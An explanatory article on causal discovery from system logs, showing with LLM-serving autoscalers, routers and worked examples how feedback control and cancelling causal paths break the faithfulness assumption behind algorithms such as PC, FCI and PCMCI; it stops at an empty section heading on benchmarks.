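# Causal discovery from logs of feedback-controlled AI systems and the failure of faithfulness

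## Causal graphs, logs and feedback controllers

Causal discovery means learning from recorded data, usually without running experiments, which variables in a system affect which others. Its algorithms check which variables are statistically related and turn the results into a diagram of causes. Most of them assume faithfulness, which means that a causal connection always leaves a statistical trace in the data. Feedback control violates that assumption. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees in any weather, so a record of indoor and outdoor temperatures shows hardly any relation between the two, even though the house loses heat to the cold air outside all winter. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argued that control systems in general defeat this kind of causal analysis, because their purpose is to hold a variable steady against outside influences. The systems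 that run AI models also contain controllers, and engineers who want to explain a slowdown or a failure often have only logs to work from.

### A model server under control

Suppose a company runs a language model on a pool of machines and wants replies to arrive within a target time. Treat the pool as one server. Let P be the amount by which latency, the wait for a reply, deviates from the target, so that P = 0 means latency is exactly on target. Request load pushes latency up in busy hours and down in quiet ones, and D is the size of that push. A capacity controller watches latency and adds or removes machines in response. O is the change in latency that this correction brings about. All three quantities are in milliseconds, and they add up:

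P = O + D

When a surge of requests raises D, latency climbs briefly. The controller adds machines until O has fallen enough to offset the surge, and P returns to zero.

Load causes latency here, as anyone can confirm by fixing the number of machines and doubling the traffic. But in the records of a well-run server, busy hours have the same latency as quiet ones. The correlation between D and P is close to zero, and it came to 0.043 when Kennaway simulated the same equation. D and O mirror each other almost perfectly, although the controller never measures the load. An analyst who inferred causes directly from these correlations would wrongly conclude that load has no effect on latency and that it acts directly on the controller.

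A log here is a table of values that a system stores while it runs normally, with nobody experimenting on it. Each row is a moment and each column is a variable. *Unlock the Potential of Fine-grained LLM Serving via Dynamic Module Scaling* (2025) presents CoCoServe, a serving system whose monitor collects variables such as GPU utilization, memory utilization, tokens per second and end-to-end latency, and feeds them to a controller that decides when to scale.

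The time between rows also affects what a log captures. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for a widely used capacity controller, the control loop runs every 15 seconds by default. If a log has one row a minute, the controller can act four times between rows, and the log may miss much of the server's reaction to a surge.

A log usually holds only a measurable part of D, such as request counts, which are easy to store, and the analyst has to treat the rest as noise. Kennaway defines the disturbance as every influence on P other than O, known or unknown. On a real server, that would include unusually long prompts and failing hardware.

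### Causal graphs, interventions and two kinds of effect

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. Every variable that can be reached from X by following the arrows is a descendant of X. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the graph contains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. In a graph of only requests and latency, an arrow runs from requests to latency. If the graph also includes queue length, the arrow from requests may lead to queue length instead, with a second arrow from queue length to latency.

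The basic theory assumes a graph without cycles, but the server's graph has one because latency affects the controller's output, which affects latency. Analysts remove the cycle by giving each moment its own copy of every variable. Latency at noon then affects the correction a few seconds later, which affects latency from then on, and no arrow points backward in time. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, does this for the Watt governor, a device with spinning balls that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

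An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into that variable and leaves the other arrows alone. An observed value, unlike one set by intervention, also carries information about its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. With the probabilities assumed there, she has about a 65% chance of a migraine on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on other days. If someone forces her to eat a banana or forbids it, the chance is 26% either way, because bananas don't cause her migraines.

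On the server, load affects latency even though the logs show little or no correlation between them, unlike the example of Cheryl's bananas, where there is a correlation but no causation. Intervening on the load alone does not reveal the effect. If traffic doubles while the controller is running, latency hardly changes once the controller has caught up. If the number of machines is also held fixed, latency jumps.

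One of these experiments measures a direct effect and the other a total effect. The direct effect of one variable on another is its effect while all intermediate variables stay fixed. For example, an extra millisecond of D adds a millisecond to P if O does not change. The total effect is the effect along all routes when the intermediate variables can respond. The total effect of a lasting change in load is close to zero on a well-controlled server.

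In Weinberger's notation for linear relations, X affects Y directly with strength α and affects an intermediate variable M with strength β, and M affects Y with strength γ. The total effect of X on Y is then α + βγ. Exercise burns calories, for instance, but it may also lead people to eat more, so its direct effect on weight can be large while its total effect is zero. An operator needs the total effect to predict whether customers will notice tomorrow's surge, but needs the direct effect to predict what happens if the controller crashes, and the near-zero correlation in the log does not show how large that direct effect is.

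### Independence and d-separation

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For events A and B, this means Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B). They are conditionally independent given C if they are independent among cases that share a value of C, which means Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C).

Zero correlation is a weaker finding than independence, because correlation detects only linear relations. Kennaway shows this with a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes. If the voltage varies smoothly and stays bounded, its long-run correlation with the current is zero, even though it completely determines the current. When the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of one against the other traces an ellipse, and a more general test of dependence would detect the connection. But if the voltage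 varies randomly, and the samples are further apart than the time over which it stays related to its own past, the plot is a shapeless cloud and no test of dependence will detect the connection.

A causal graph determines which independencies to expect, and we can work them out from three small arrangements of variables. The first is a chain, such as requests → queue length → latency in a server with no controller. The two ends are dependent, but among moments with the same queue length, the request count adds no information about latency. The second is a fork, where one variable causes two others, as Cheryl's deficiency causes both the bananas and the migraines. The two effects are dependent until we condition on the deficiency.

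Conditioning on a collider has the opposite effect and can make its independent causes dependent. Suppose that heavy traffic and hardware faults both raise latency and are independent in the full log. When latency is high, they are dependent, because a slow reply in light traffic makes a fault a more likely explanation. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has a similar effect, so an engineer who studies only rows where a latency alarm went off may find a relation between traffic and faults that does not exist in the full log.

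The general rule is d-separation. A set of variables Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. No set d-separates two variables joined by an arrow, because the arrow is itself a path with no middle variable.

### The Markov condition and faithfulness

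Under the Markov condition, if Z d-separates X and Y in the graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in the data. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* states the condition as every variable being independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Faithfulness is the converse. If Z does not d-separate X and Y, then they are dependent given Z, so the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Kennaway sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

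The Markov condition is a safer assumption than faithfulness, but it requires a sensible choice of variables. It can fail when a common cause is missing from the table or when columns overlap by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three unrelated quantities X, Y and Z. The sums X + Y and Y + Z are dependent, although neither affects the other. A server log with one column for total tokens and another for output tokens has the same problem.

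The Markov condition alone cannot show that an arrow is absent. As Weinberger notes, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, so it is compatible with any data. Discovery algorithms use faithfulness to justify removing arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological principle rather than a law about causes. Under this principle, a graph that implies an independence found in the data is preferable to one that merely permits it.

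On the server, that preference leads to the wrong graph. The true graph has an arrow from D to P, so faithfulness requires the two to be dependent, but their correlation in the log is too small to tell from zero. Weinberger finds the same failure in the unfolded graph, which has no cycles. There, a brief change in workload at the first time step has a causal path to the engine's speed a hundred steps later, yet the two are uncorrelated if the governor works. This counts against the objection that the loop is to blame because d-separation, as defined above, applies to graphs without cycles. Boone (2021) argued roughly this about self-regulating systems in general.

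In causal discovery, faithfulness is a relation between a causal graph and a probability distribution, and it can fail even when the graph describes the system correctly. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, use the word differently. They call an explanation "faithful" when it matches what the model does.

### The control loop

A controller measures a quantity, the controlled variable P, and acts to keep it near a target, the set point R. It influences P through its output, O, and everything else that affects P is the disturbance, D. On the server, P is the deviation from the target latency, so R = 0. Kennaway's definition excludes passive restraints, such as a nail that holds a board in place, because a controller must draw on a source of energy to push back.

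How much of the disturbance remains in P depends on how the controller computes O from the error, R − P. A proportional controller sets the correction O to a fixed multiple of the present error, O = k(R − P), where k is the gain. With R = 0 and P = O + D, this gives P = −kP + D, and so P = D/(1 + k). Some error always remains, because without an error there would be no correction. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, show that the same fraction, 1/(1 + k), of a step change in the set point remains as error, so gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 of the step. Raising the gain further cannot eliminate the error, because their example system oscillates more and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

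The remaining error helps someone reading a log, because P is still proportional to D. The two remain correlated even though the effect has shrunk, at least until the effect becomes smaller than the error in measuring latency.

An integral controller adjusts the rate at which O changes:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

O stops changing only when P = R, so if the load settles at a new level, O settles at −D and P at zero. In *Integral action*, Boyd notes that a constant error produces a constant correction under proportional control but a growing one once the controller has an integral term. Åström and Murray prove that the steady-state error is zero whenever a steady state exists, even if the process is nonlinear. Biologists call this behavior perfect adaptation, meaning a temporary response to a lasting change, followed by a return to the original value.

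This happens for any gain k that keeps the loop stable. Integral control is also common. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, cited by Åström and Murray, 94.4% of the controllers combined a proportional and an integral term, and another 3.7% added a third term that responds to the error's rate of change. The erasure ends when an actuator reaches its maximum, because this breaks the feedback loop. A server that has run out of spare machines will therefore slow down again as load rises.

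Feedforward control can achieve the same result by measuring the disturbance instead of P and calculating the output that should offset it. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of a homeowner who measures the outdoor temperature X every morning and sets the cooling C, where the indoor temperature is X − C plus noise. To keep the house at an average of y₀ in all weather, C must equal X − y₀ on average. If C follows X with a factor of 0.999 instead of 1, the cancellation is inexact and the indoor temperature again depends somewhat on X. Kennaway adds that a feedforward controller does not oppose any disturbance it does not sense. A feedback controller does not need the exact factor or a list of disturbances, because it responds to changes in P, whatever their cause.

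In the causal graph of a feedforward controller, the disturbance D affects P both directly and through O, and the two effects cancel. With feedback, D affects O only through P.

Real serving systems use both feedforward and feedback control. The controller in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) is close to feedforward. It predicts latency from the arrival rate and the size of requests, for each number of model copies it might run, and picks the capacity before acting. It missed a latency target in 7 of 127 control cycles. A controller that provisions for token throughput and takes no latency target missed one in 27 of 128, though it ran fewer copies on average. *Taming the Chaos* (2025) reports that latency changes so abruptly that scaling capacity in proportion to it would cause oscillation. Its system applies cautious negative feedback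 to latency and scales capacity proportionally only for metrics that behave linearly.

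## How discovery algorithms build a graph from logs

The best-known discovery algorithm, PC, is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It repeatedly tests whether two columns of a log are independent given some set of other columns. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of such tests, PC assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, correct test results and causal sufficiency. Causal sufficiency means that the log includes every common cause of the variables in it. PC also assumes a graph without cycles, so the first example here is a server without a controller.

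### Running PC by hand

Suppose a model server runs on a fixed number of machines. Its log has columns for the arrival rate of requests (A), the average prompt length (L), the queue length (Q) and latency (T). Arrivals and long prompts both lengthen the queue, and a longer queue raises latency, so the true graph is A → Q ← L with a further arrow Q → T. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, use a graph of the same shape to explain PC. If we rescale every variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the relations might be:

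Q = 0.6A + 0.6L + noise

T = 0.8Q + noise

A, L and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian. These equations give the following correlations:

| | A | L | Q | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| T | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1 |

PC doesn't take the equations as input. It starts by joining every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which makes six edges here. In the first round, it tests each pair without conditioning on anything. Only A and L are uncorrelated, so PC deletes the edge A–L and records that the empty set separated them.

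In the second round it conditions on one variable at a time, chosen from the current neighbors of the pair. For linear Gaussian data the test uses the partial correlation, which measures the relation that remains between two variables after we subtract what a third one predicts about each. For A and T given Q, it is:

(0.48 − 0.60 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0 / 0.48 = 0

PC therefore deletes A–T and records {Q} as the separating set. It deletes L–T by the same calculation. The edges A–Q, L–Q and Q–T remain, with partial correlations between 0.41 and 0.75 in this round and around 0.6 in the next, where PC conditions on two variables. No variable then has enough neighbors to form a larger conditioning set, so PC stops deleting edges, and the three that remain form the skeleton.

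PC now looks for colliders in each trio where two variables share a neighbor but have no edge between them. In the trio A–Q–L, the empty set separated A and L. If Q were the middle of a chain or a fork, they would become independent only after conditioning on Q, so Q must be a collider, and PC draws A → Q ← L. In the trio A–Q–T, the separating set contained Q, so Q is not a collider. Since the arrow from A already points into Q, the edge between Q and T must point away from Q. PC draws Q → T and has recovered the true graph.

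That last step is called propagation. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) lists three propagation rules. Each rule directs an edge one way because the other way would create a new collider or a cycle.

Correlations in a real log are never exactly zero, so PC uses a significance test to decide which ones to treat as zero. With 1,000 independent rows and the usual 5% significance level, the cutoff is a correlation of about 0.06. Kennaway's simulated controller left a correlation of 0.043 between load and latency, so PC would delete that edge. But consecutive rows of a server log are rarely independent, because a long queue at one moment usually means a long queue a moment later. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which this kind of persistence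 raised PC's false positive rate to as much as 25% for some pairs of variables, instead of the intended 5%.

### Where faithfulness enters

The Markov condition justifies the edges that PC keeps. If no arrow joins two variables, they are independent given the parents of one of them, and Colombo and Maathuis explain that PC will test the pair conditional on those parents if its tests are accurate. A pair that stays dependent in every test must therefore have an arrow between them.

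PC removes the edge between two variables as soon as it finds one conditioning set that makes them independent. Faithfulness justifies the deletion, because under that assumption the independence implies that there is no arrow between them.

A deletion is also final, because PC only tests pairs that still have an edge. In the example, A and L have a partial correlation of −0.56 given Q, but PC never calculates it. This does no harm there, because A and L have no direct connection. On the controlled server, the disturbance D and the latency deviation P are directly connected but almost uncorrelated, so PC wrongly deletes their edge in the first round. It then never calculates their partial correlation given the controller's output O, which is 1 because P = O + D and would have revealed the connection.

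A wrong deletion can also cause other mistakes. Colombo and Maathuis describe a system of five variables in which a faulty test removes the real edge between X₃ and X₄. PC should later remove a false edge between X₂ and X₄, which are independent given X₁ and X₃. But X₃ is no longer a neighbor of X₄, so PC never conditions on that set and the false edge stays. If PC examines the pairs in a different order, it removes the false edge before the real one.

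This dependence on order can be severe when a table has many columns and few rows. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on a dataset of 5,361 yeast genes measured in 63 organisms, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges, but only about 1,500 edges appeared in all 25 runs. Their variant, PC-stable, finishes all the tests with conditioning sets of one size before it updates the lists of neighbors, so the skeleton no longer depends on the order. Like PC, it never retests a deleted edge.

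The search for colliders relies on faithfulness too. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, divide the assumption into adjacency-faithfulness, which justifies deleting edges, and orientation-faithfulness, which justifies directing them. They show that orientation-faithfulness can fail even when adjacency-faithfulness holds. Suppose the same share of requests from every region goes to a slow overflow center, and the customer's region determines which of two equally fast data centers handles the rest. Region affects the choice of center and the choice of center affects latency, but region and latency are independent without conditioning on anything. PC correctly deletes the edge between region and latency. Because the separating set was empty, PC then treats the choice of center as a collider and, however much data it has, draws the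 arrow between center and latency backwards, from latency to center.

### Markov equivalence

PC could direct every edge in the server example only because the log included prompt length. Without that column, A and T are still independent given Q, but there is no collider. The chain A → Q → T, its reverse and a fork with Q in the middle all imply this independence, so PC leaves both edges undirected.

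Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. They have the same skeleton and the same colliders whose parents are not adjacent. PC's output represents the whole class, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and an undirected edge where it doesn't. Huber points out in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* that outside knowledge can narrow the class. For example, a variable cannot cause another that always precedes it in time.

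Experiments can also settle the remaining directions. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes a common workflow in which researchers get the skeleton from observational data and then intervene to direct its edges. An edge that PC has wrongly deleted is not in the skeleton, so researchers following this workflow have no reason to test it.

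PC has helped find real causes. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that used it to rank 21,326 plant genes by their estimated effect on flowering time, from only 47 samples. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering time. Researchers could test nine of the others with mutant plants, and four of those affected it too. These experiments covered only genes near the top of the ranking, so they don't show how many real causes PC missed.

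### Hidden causes, scores and noise

Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, drops the assumption that the log includes every common cause. It begins with PC's deletions, runs more tests and then marks the two ends of each edge separately. Suppose two servers have independent streams of requests, and an unlogged network fault sometimes slows both. Their latencies are correlated, but each server's requests are independent of the other server's latency. The collider rule therefore puts an arrowhead at both ends of the edge between the two latencies. The arrowheads mean that neither latency causes the other, so the two must share a hidden cause. On the edges between requests and latency, FCI puts a circle at the requests' end, because independence tests alone can't determine whether requests affect latency or merely share a hidden cause with it. FCI needs faithfulness for the same reason as PC.

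Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) scores each candidate graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra edges. It starts with no edges and adds whichever one improves the score most, until no addition helps. It then removes edges as long as that improves the score. *Comparing Causal Bayesian Networks Estimated from Data* groups GES with PC and FCI as methods that assume faithfulness, while Glymour and colleagues write that it needs some weaker condition that is "not totally clear yet". A weaker condition may not help much with a controlled system, because GES considers one edge at a time, and an edge between two uncorrelated variables does not improve the fit by itself.

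LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, replaces faithfulness with the assumption that the noise is non-Gaussian. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we predict Y from X, the error is the noise, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2, and the size of the error depends on Y. When Y is 2, X must be 1 and the error is zero, but when Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1. LiNGAM picks the direction in which the error is independent of the predictor. With Gaussian variables, the error is independent in both directions, so the method cannot tell cause from effect.

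With more variables, LiNGAM estimates the strength of every arrow. It doesn't treat a zero correlation as proof that an arrow is absent, so it doesn't need to assume faithfulness. The related methods that Huber describes for nonlinear effects with additive noise don't need this assumption either. But standard LiNGAM assumes linear effects, no hidden common causes and no cycles, and a controller creates a cycle.

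Local Causal Discovery tests for a single arrow instead of building a whole graph. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, describe the test for three variables C, X and Y, where X is already known not to cause C. If C and X are dependent, X and Y are dependent, and C and Y are independent given X, the algorithm infers that X causes Y and that the two share no hidden cause. On the server without a controller, C could be arrivals, X queue length and Y latency. The two correlations are 0.60 and 0.80 and the partial correlation is zero, so the algorithm correctly infers that queue length affects latency. If queue length and latency had a hidden common cause, queue length would be a collider between that cause and arrivals, and conditioning on queue length would make arrivals and latency dependent. This reasoning assumes faithfulness, which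 rules out a coincidental independence.

### Logs as time series

Most logs record when things happened, which helps tell cause from effect because effects cannot precede causes. Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) note in *TCD-Arena* that this makes delayed effects easier to identify, but that telling cause from effect within a single time step is about as hard as in data without time stamps.

Granger causality tests whether the past of one variable helps predict another once we know the past of everything else in the log. An engineer might predict latency from its own recent values and the recent queue length, then check whether adding the arrival rate improves the prediction. Unlike PC's first round, this test conditions on the whole past, which holds the logged intermediate variables fixed, so it can expose a direct effect that another causal path offsets. If the prediction doesn't improve,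 the analyst still has to assume a form of faithfulness to conclude that no effect exists.

The accuracy of Granger causality also depends on how often the system records a row. Glymour and colleagues report that the method is very accurate if the sampling interval matches the time an effect takes and there are no hidden common causes, but very sensitive to coarser sampling. It is therefore a poor fit for logs whose rows are recorded less often than the controller acts.

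Conditioning on the whole past also makes real effects harder to detect when there are many variables. Runge and colleagues demonstrated this with the known effect of Pacific sea temperatures on air temperatures in British Columbia. When they added an artificial variable that the sea temperature influenced, the test that conditions on the whole past detected the real effect in 53% of simulated runs. With six more irrelevant variables, the rate fell to 40%.

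Their algorithm, PCMCI, kept it above 80%. PCMCI first uses a version of PC to select a short list of likely parents for each variable. It then tests each possible delayed effect while conditioning only on the likely parents of the cause and those of the effect. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) lists faithfulness, causal sufficiency, the absence of effects within a time step and relations that stay the same over time among its assumptions. A later version, PCMCI+, allows effects within a time step. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) defines both adjacency-faithfulness and standard faithfulness for PCMCI+.

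In its first round of selection, PCMCI drops every past variable that is uncorrelated with the target. The second stage may therefore fail to condition on a variable whose influence a controller hides. Runge and colleagues consider the absence of a link a more robust finding than its presence, provided that the data faithfully represent the process and the test can detect nonlinear effects. Faithfulness fails in a controlled system, so a missing link there is weak evidence that there is no effect.

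### Graphs with cycles

A log may also come from a system whose graph has loops, with no time order to unfold them. The usual rule for reading independencies from a graph, d-separation, can then fail. Suppose two services call each other, so that each one's latency affects the other's, and each also receives its own independent stream of requests. According to d-separation, the two streams are independent given both latencies. This holds if the relations are linear, but it can be false if they aren't.

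Sigma-separation is a more cautious rule that also works for nonlinear loops. Under d-separation, conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork always blocks the path, but under sigma-separation it blocks the path only if one of that variable's arrows along the path leads out of its loop. In the example, the path between the streams passes through the first latency and then the second. The arrow from the first latency to the second stays inside the loop, so conditioning on the first does not block the path. The second latency is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path. Sigma-separation therefore does not imply that the streams are independent given both latencies. In a graph without cycles, no arrow stays inside a loop, so the two rules agree.

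The matching version of faithfulness is sigma-faithfulness, which holds when the data's only independencies are those that sigma-separation implies. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, proved that under this condition FCI's output is correct even for systems with feedback, although FCI was designed for graphs without cycles. The proof requires that the system's equations have unique solutions and that rows were logged regardless of the variables' values.

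An arrow from X to Y in the output means that X affects Y, possibly through other variables, and that Y does not affect X. An analyst can't use the output to establish that a loop exists, because some graph without cycles, possibly with hidden common causes, always implies the same independencies. Blom and Mooij add that PC's output is also correct when read this way, if there are no hidden common causes.

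The cycle in the controlled server's graph is therefore not enough by itself to make FCI fail. But the graph also has an arrow from D to P, and under either rule, no conditioning set separates two variables joined by an arrow. If D and P are independent in the log, the log violates sigma-faithfulness too, and Mooij and Claassen's guarantee does not apply.

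## When parallel paths cancel

Path cancellation occurs when two causal routes between the same variables have effects that sum to zero. A feedforward controller produces it by giving a disturbance a second route to the controlled variable, through the controller's output, that offsets the direct one. Cancellation can also occur without a loop or a controller. Philosophers usually discuss it through an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills promote thrombosis by raising the level of a blood-clotting chemical, but they also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who don't.

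### A triangle that PC gets wrong

Suppose a router sends longer prompts to faster machines. X is the length of a prompt, M the speed of the machine that handles it and Y the latency of the reply, each on a scale where the average is zero:

M = 0.8X + noise

Y = 0.4X − 0.5M + noise

X and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. An extra unit of length adds 0.4 to latency directly. It also raises machine speed by 0.8, which reduces latency by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total effect of length (X) on latency (Y) is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

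The correlation is 0.62 between X and M, −0.35 between M and Y, and zero between X and Y. PC therefore deletes the edge X–Y in its first round and records the empty set as the pair's separating set. The other two edges survive every test. Because the separating set does not contain M, PC treats M as a collider and returns X → M ← Y.

The output omits the arrow from X to Y and reverses the arrow from M to Y. An extra unit of machine speed reduces latency by 0.5 for a prompt of any given length, but an engineer who trusted the output would conclude that faster machines would not shorten the wait. The engineer would also conclude that latency determines which machine a request gets.

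More data will not correct this. The log contains evidence of the direct effect, because X and Y have a partial correlation of 0.30 given M. However, PC never calculates this partial correlation after deleting the edge.

### When the paths nearly cancel

If the direct effect is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the total effect is 0.05, and X and Y have a correlation of about 0.045. Faithfulness now holds, but detecting the correlation takes a lot of data. The table shows how many independent rows a test at the 5% level needs to detect it 80% of the time.

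| Direct effect of X on Y | Total effect | Correlation | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 98,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 3,900 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.089 | 990 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.176 | 250 |

With a direct effect of 0.45 and a log of 1,000 rows, the test would miss the correlation about 70% of the time, and PC would usually draw the same wrong graph as before. If the test conditions on M, however, about 70 rows are enough to detect the direct effect with the same reliability.

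If the log is long enough for PC to keep the edge, PC finds the correct skeleton, with all three edges, but can't direct any of them. The collider rule needs two variables with no edge between them, and here every pair has one. With a shorter log, PC gives a definite but wrong answer.

### How often cancellation should happen

The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Each triangle corresponds to a point in a three-dimensional space, with one axis for each coefficient. The paths cancel only where the direct effect equals minus the product of the other two coefficients, and those points form a surface, which has no volume. Larger graphs have more such surfaces, but a finite number of them still has no volume.

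Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that in linear models, the set of coefficient values that violate faithfulness has Lebesgue measure zero. Spirtes and colleagues (1993) and Meek (1995) concluded that an exact cancellation has probability zero whenever an analyst's beliefs about the coefficients follow a smooth probability distribution.

That conclusion depends on the smooth distribution. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes concede in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that background knowledge can make such a distribution unreasonable, and that the argument has little force for anyone who wants protection against the worst case. Andersen argued the first point in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013). She notes that rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people meet them all the time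 because they don't pick numbers at random from the number line.

Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. Salt in the water affects the slugs' muscle cells in several ways, but two ion pumps working together keep the balance of ions inside the cells steady. Internal and external salinity are therefore independent over the range the slugs live in. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died early and left fewer offspring, so evolution has made balanced values common.

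Her argument is about evolved systems, but it applies at least as well to engineered ones. An operator who wants customers to wait the same time whether their prompts are long or short will adjust the router until the two effects cancel. Assuming the smooth distribution means assuming that the operator picks the settings at random.

Neither evolution nor an engineer can match two coefficients exactly, so this objection doesn't refute the theorem. But a close match can still mislead an algorithm. An operator who gets within 0.01 of perfect balance hides the connection from anyone without tens of thousands of rows. Andersen likewise argues that researchers should worry as much about apparent violations, where only the data look unfaithful, as about genuine ones. Researchers can't tell the two apart unless they already know the causal structure.

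### Strong faithfulness

Statisticians deal with near-cancellation by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. Strong faithfulness requires every partial correlation to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value, unless the graph forces it to be zero. The triangle with a direct effect of 0.45 is faithful but not strongly faithful for λ = 0.05.

A guarantee about errors in a finite log needs a threshold of this kind. For any number of rows, some value of the direct effect is so close to 0.4 that the test will probably miss the correlation, so an analyst can't use faithfulness alone to decide how many rows are enough. Strong faithfulness makes that possible by ruling out correlations too small to find.

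The stronger assumption is also much less likely to hold. Requiring a margin of λ also excludes coefficients near each surface of exact cancellations, and the region they fill has volume. Suppose each of the triangle's three coefficients is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In about 7% of triangles, the correlation between X and Y is then smaller in magnitude than 0.06, the cutoff for 1,000 rows.

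That figure counts only one of the correlations that could be too small. In a graph where every pair of variables has an arrow, faithfulness requires each pair to remain dependent given every set of the other variables. That is 6 requirements for three variables and 11,520 for ten. Uhler and colleagues (2013) studied the geometry of the slabs where these correlations are too small and found that together they fill much of the parameter space. Their result undermines the measure-zero defense even for systems that nobody has tuned, because an algorithm working from a finite log needs correlations to differ from zero by some margin.

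### Violations that the data can reveal

Zhang and Spirtes assume that the Markov condition holds and call a violation of faithfulness detectable if the recorded distribution is not faithful to any acyclic graph of the variables. A violation is undetectable if the distribution is unfaithful to the true graph but faithful to a wrong one, because the data then look exactly as they would if the wrong graph were true.

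The triangle is undetectable. Its only independence is the one between X and Y, which is also the only one that X → M ← Y implies. In the Gaussian case, we can even write down the impostor. Let X and Y be independent, with variances of 1 and 1.25, and let

M = 0.8X − 0.4Y + noise

where the noise has variance 0.8. This system produces exactly the same joint distribution as the router, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. A scoring method such as GES can't either. The wrong graph fits the data as well as the true one and has one edge fewer, so a penalty for extra edges favors it.

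The failure of faithfulness is detectable in a different example, which Zhang and Spirtes adapt from Judea Pearl. Someone flips two fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they don't. The bell has a 0.5 chance of ringing whichever way either coin lands, so it is independent of each coin taken alone. The coins are also independent of each other, so under faithfulness the graph has no arrows between the three variables. But then the coins would also be independent given the bell. They aren't, because a ring makes a mismatch more likely, so no acyclic graph is faithful to this combination of independence and dependence.

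In the bell example, no effects cancel along separate paths. Zhang and Spirtes find that every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves cancellation between multiple causal connections. The reverse is not true, because a cancellation can become detectable if the log has more columns.

Suppose the router's log also records the rate at which the machine generates tokens, N, and that M affects latency only through N. The true graph is X → M → N → Y plus an arrow from X to Y, and the two routes still cancel. PC deletes X–Y in the first round, then X–N given M, and finally M–Y given both X and N. This leaves the chain X–M–N–Y. The separating sets imply that neither M nor N is a collider, and in a faithful chain without colliders, the two ends must be dependent. An analyst can see that something is wrong because X and Y are independent, but PC does not flag the contradiction.

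Logging an intermediate variable on each route also helps reveal the failure of faithfulness. In the full version of the thrombosis example, the table includes both the clotting chemical and pregnancy. Taking the pill and thrombosis are independent both unconditionally and given the two intermediates. Only the second separating set contains pregnancy, whereas under faithfulness either every separating set would contain it or none would. Zhang and Spirtes prove that such a conflict always appears when adjacency-faithfulness holds and orientation-faithfulness fails. A variant of PC called Conservative PC checks for these conflicts and leaves the affected edges undirected.

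Outside knowledge can reveal a failure of faithfulness even in the plain triangle. The router picks a machine before the reply exists, so latency cannot affect M, and an engineer who knows this will reject PC's arrow from Y to M. With that arrow ruled out, no graph is faithful to the data. The independencies alone still don't show which connection is missing, but the engineer could find out by varying prompt length while holding the machine's speed fixed.

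### Cancellation in a benchmark

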